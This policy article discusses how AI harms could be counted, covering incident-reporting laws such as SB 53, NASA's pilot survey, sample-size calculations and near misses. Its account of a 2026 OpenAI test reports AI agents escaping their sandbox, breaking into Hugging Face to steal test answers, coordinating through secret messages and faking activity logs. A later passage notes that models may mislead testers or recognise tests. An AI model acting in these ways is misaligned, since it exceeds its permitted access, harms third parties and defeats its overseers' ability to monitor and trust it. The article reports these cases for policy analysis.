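California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the trade news site Forkast. It requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than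 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York lawmakers had earlier proposed a broader definition. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that this definition could have covered the theft or escape of a model even if no harm followed.

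The public will see very little of what companies report. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must give the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary. Developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, through a channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential. According to Arnold and Llerena, an incident report need contain little more than a date and a brief description. A yearly summary of such reports could give the number of incidents, but not the total number of conversations or test runs needed to calculate a rate.

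### A break-in below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their sealed test environment while the company was testing how well its models could hack. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

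California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but they doubted the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

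Both judgments came before late August, when outside investigators published their findings, including the faked logs. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only an investigation could establish, even though a report is meant to prompt that investigation.

At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Without an independent check, the state can't tell whether an empty register means that there were no incidents, that none met the threshold, or that companies didn't report them.

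### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely. The brief makes seven recommendations for state and EU rules:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
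- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigation of serious cases
- make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible
- specify which data developers must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan and make repairs, and share what they learn

The rule on keeping data may matter most for measurement. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts, and a developer that keeps its records can recount incidents if the definition changes. However, the seven recommendations do not include a request for exposure figures. Including near misses would also make the count jump in the first year, as German drug reports did after a rule change, so analysts would have to keep the old categories separate.

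The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University is more concerned about AI systems that laws on frontier models don't cover. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than by the computing power used to train its model. They want reports from the whole supply chain because developers of downloadable models can't see what goes wrong on other people's computers. They also want common standards for reporting and investigating incidents, and cheaper ways to report, since the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

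Wei and Heim doubt that one reporting system can serve every purpose. They suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, because a company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where companies already accept some official data collection. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal reporting.

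### Why aviation reports can't give rates

Aviation regulators know how many flights take off, so they have the exposure data that AI researchers usually lack. They still can't calculate reliable rates from voluntary reports. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report errors and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents, a restriction meant to encourage candour.

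GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), by the US Congress's auditors, explains that aviation's voluntary reporting system can't provide reliable rates because people choose whether to report. Their willingness to report also changes. In 2006, reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped after a fatal wrong-runway accident in Kentucky.

Even for bird strikes on aircraft, estimates of the share reported vary widely. GAO cites a 2003 estimate that up to 80% of strikes were missing from the FAA's wildlife database. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study which estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. If the share had risen from 20% to 91%, the number of reported strikes would have more than quadrupled even if the number of actual strikes had stayed the same.

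Underreporting can also distort comparisons between places. *Use of fleet Data Analytics to model Bird Strike threat* (Pilon, 2024) compared official reports with electronic aircraft logbooks collected by Airbus.

| Bird strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings | Official reports | Aircraft logbooks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019–2023 | 60.7 | 153.6 |
| European airlines, 2022–2023 | 140.1 | 174.7 |

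In the official reports, the European flights hit birds 2.3 times as often as the American ones, but in the logbooks the difference is only 14%. In both American sources, a strike was more likely the longer a runway had stood unused, so incomplete reports can still help identify a cause.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA tried to fill the gap with a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the idea grew out of a White House commission that wanted to cut the rate of fatal air accidents by a factor of five within ten years.

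Each month, NASA's contractor drew a random sample of pilots from a public FAA register. Interviewers telephoned them and asked how many hours and flights they had flown in the past 60 days, and how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes, engine failures or near collisions. Each interview therefore covered both events and exposure. The team had also tried periods of 30 and 90 days. Over longer periods pilots reported more events in total but fewer per flight, probably because they forgot some.

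Between April 2001 and December 2004, interviewers surveyed 29,882 pilots, of whom 25,105 answered the airline questionnaire. The National Research Council estimates that 85% of the eligible airline pilots interviewers could locate completed it. Allowing for those they couldn't locate lowers the response rate to 69%, or 64–67% by GAO's estimate, which is still higher than most surveys of the public get today.

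According to CBS News, the survey's figures for bird strikes, midair near collisions and runway intrusions were at least double those from other government sources. The Associated Press spent 14 months trying to obtain the data, but NASA refused, saying that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their commercial interests.

FAA officials did not believe the survey could measure true rates. Part of the gap between the survey and official figures came from definitions, since NASA asked about every bird strike and the FAA required reports only of those that caused significant damage. Two pilots in the same cockpit could also report the same event, so any estimate of a national total had to account for crew size. But the official systems were certainly missing events too, and nobody had set up a check to show how much of the gap each problem explained.

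The survey also had serious faults. The National Academies' chapter *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* lists many impossible or very unlikely answers. For example, 161 pilots reported a total of 541 accidental landings without clearance. Four of them accounted for 363, including one who reported 303 in a period with fewer than 14 flights. Removing those four would cut the estimated rate by two-thirds. Interviewers could have questioned these numbers during the phone call if their software had flagged them.

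The sample was also skewed. To find airline pilots in the register, the team selected people with a flight engineer's certificate, which newer jets no longer required. As a result, wide-body jets made up 29% of the aircraft in the survey, compared with 17% in official statistics.

NASA's team carried out some checks on its pilot survey. Reports of bird strikes rose and fell with the seasons, as expected, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passengers much less often. These patterns suggest that the survey could detect real changes, but they don't show that its rates were right. The team had chosen questions that other sources couldn't answer, so it had little to compare its results with. It asked pilots to have their logbooks ready but didn't record whether they used them. Two expert groups that were supposed to assess the data never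 saw the individual answers.

NASA passed a web version of the survey to the pilots' union in January 2007, but the union did not plan to continue it in its original form. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* quotes the survey's designers, who defended the data as "of good quality and ready for meaningful analysis". A National Research Council committee, which could examine only a redacted version of the data, advised against using that version to estimate rates or trends. The committee still considered surveys a sound way to measure aviation safety, and GAO called the project a successful proof of concept.

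An AI survey could easily fail for the same reasons. Its designers would need to include some questions whose answers they could check against records, such as whether the respondent reported a fraud to their bank. Before the first interview, they should also agree with regulators and companies on which checks would be convincing. The FAA never accepted the premise of NASA's survey, and when the results arrived, there was no agreed way to settle the dispute.

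### A system with five parts

No single source covers every AI harm, but five sources could cover many of them.

| Part | Harms it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random survey | Scams, fake sexual images and other harms that victims notice | Hidden, fatal or very rare harms |
| Case review at hospitals, courts and fraud units | Self-harm, delusions, wrongful arrests, large losses | People who never reach those institutions |
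| Audited company logs | Bad chatbot replies, agents that break rules, biased loan decisions | What happens after the conversation, and most use of downloadable models |
| Published exposure figures | Any harm that needs a rate | The harm itself |
| Incident reports | New and unexpected harms | How common they are |

The survey would ask a fresh random sample each year about the past 12 months, using the same wording each time. The National Crime Victimization Survey is a useful model, and the National Academies' *Sample Surveys* notes that the crime survey shares key features with NASA's. Interviewers would ask for details after every yes answer and, with permission, check a sample of those answers against bank or police records.

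For case review, a health ministry could choose a nationally representative sample of 20 hospitals, as drug-safety researchers do when they look for injuries in patient records. Staff would ask every self-harm patient the same questions about chatbot use, and reviewers would read the conversations of patients who agreed. If 2% of these patients had discussed their plans with a chatbot, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 patients in each period, far fewer than a survey of the general public would need. Reviewers could also examine random samples of fraud files and of criminal cases involving facial recognition. They would learn how often AI was involved, though not always whether the harm would have happened without it.

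Company logs are AI's equivalent of flight recorders. FAA officials expected recorder data to make NASA's survey unnecessary, and the number of airlines with approved programmes for analysing such data rose from three in 1997 to 21 in 2008. Recorders give precise figures, but they don't show what a pilot intended, and small private aircraft usually don't have them. Chatbot logs have similar gaps. Auditors would need to draw their own random sample, including conversations the company's classifier hadn't flagged, and developers would have to store logs where AI agents can't alter them. For loans, auditors could detect unfair refusals that no applicant could have noticed by resubmitting past applications to a bank's model with only the postcode changed.

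Companies would also publish monthly exposure figures for each version of a product, such as conversations by subject, agent runs and miles driven. Incident reports would then be used for what they do best, drawing attention to harms that nobody thought to ask about. If reports of a new kind of scam began to arrive, next year's survey could include a question on it.

These sources would be easier to analyze if they all described incidents in the same way. According to Wei and Heim, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes one reporting standard across government, industry and non-profits. A shared standard would also help researchers match cases that appear on several lists.

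### How many people would the survey need?

Suppose 0.5% of adults lose money to an AI-assisted scam in one year and 0.75% do in the next. The number of people needed in each wave, or round of the survey, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in the two waves. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Each wave therefore needs about 15,600 people.

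False positives increase that number, because they add random variation without adding any victims. The table assumes that all real victims say yes.

| Unharmed people who say yes | Shares saying yes in the two waves | People needed per wave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% and 0.75% | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.60% and 0.85% | 18,100 |
| 1% | 1.50% and 1.74% | 41,000 |

If follow-up questions reduced false positives from 1% to 0.1%, they would save nearly 23,000 interviews per wave. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Even with no false positives, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% would require about 86,000 people. Weighting the sample to match the population also adds uncertainty. If it increased the variance by half, a required sample of 15,600 would become 23,400.

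A larger sample doesn't help if the false-positive rate changes. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.5%, but news about voice cloning raises the share of unharmed people who report harm from 1% to 1.25%. The observed share would rise from 1.50% to 1.74%, just as it would if real harm had grown by half. Only checks on individual answers could distinguish a rise in false reports from a rise in harm, so researchers would have to repeat those checks in every survey wave.

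### Cost, privacy and changing technology

Such a survey would cost millions of dollars. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that NASA spent over $11 million on its pilot survey, including several years of development, or about $370 per interview. At that price, 15,600 interviews would cost $5.8 million and 41,000 would cost $15 million, without adjusting for two decades of inflation. A government could save money by adding AI questions to a crime survey it already runs. Even the full price is small compared with the $165 billion gap between the FTC's two estimates of fraud losses in a single year.

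Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for hospital records and conversations with chatbots. NASA's experience shows that adding privacy protections too late can make the data less useful. To hide pilots' identities, the agency grouped answers by year before releasing them, so outside researchers couldn't study seasonal patterns or the effects of a new procedure. GAO notes that other agencies let approved researchers work with sensitive data under controlled conditions, and an AI survey could plan for this from the start. Auditors could read chatbot conversations inside the company and take away only the totals. Some people would still refuse to take part, which could bias the results.

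Fixed questions may become outdated as AI changes, but measuring a trend requires consistent wording. NASA refused for this reason when the FAA asked it to revise its questionnaire partway through. An AI survey can avoid part of the problem by describing the harm instead of the technology. "Someone imitated a person you know to get money from you" will make sense for longer than a question about deepfakes. When a question must change, researchers can ask half the sample the old version and half the new one, but this gives only a rough conversion between them. If 0.6% of 7,800 people said yes to the old wording and 0.9% of another 7,800 to the new one, the true ratio of new to old could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.2. It would be better to change the main questions rarely and add new ones alongside them.

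Some harms are too rare for any survey to track. To detect a rise from 1 to 1.5 cases per 100,000 people, each survey wave would need about 7.8 million respondents. Case review works better for these harms because hospitals and courts bring the cases together. Other harms are spread thinly across the whole population. If AI-generated articles gradually make people less able to tell what is true, no one can report the loss or go to a hospital for it. Researchers can measure how many such articles people read and run experiments on the effects, but they would have to report the results separately from any count of victims.

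### Catastrophes that haven't happened yet

We can learn little about the largest risks from past frequencies. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If models escaped control and did harm on that scale at random once every ten years on average, there would still be a 67% chance of four years without such an event. If it happened once every thousand years, the chance would be 99.6%. Four years without one would therefore hardly help us distinguish between these two risks, although one is a hundred times the other. The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but each new generation of models may be more capable than the last.

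Near misses are more common, so people can learn from them sooner. Their connection to catastrophes is simple to write down:

expected catastrophes = near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

With better reporting, we could count near misses, but we still wouldn't know how likely each one was to become a catastrophe. If there were 100 near misses a year and each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, we would expect one catastrophe every 10,000 years. If the chance were one in 1,000, we would expect one every ten years. Aviation has not solved this problem either, despite having far more data than AI researchers do. The National Research Council found that no one had shown that changes in the rate of minor accidents or incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal ones.

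A drop in near misses could also be misleading. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this problem. If a new model attempts fewer escapes in tests, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising a test. Developers can at least run the same tests on every model and publish the number of runs, so that readers don't mistake an increase in testing for an increase in danger.

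Investigators can learn more from a near miss by asking what kept it from becoming an accident. The National Research Council gives the example of an engine failing during take-off, when a pilot who reacts correctly can usually prevent an accident. Studying those flights can improve training for other pilots. After the Hugging Face breach, the equivalent questions were which of OpenAI's safeguards had failed, which had worked, and how close the agents had come to doing something worse. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could study only 18 days of activity and that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.
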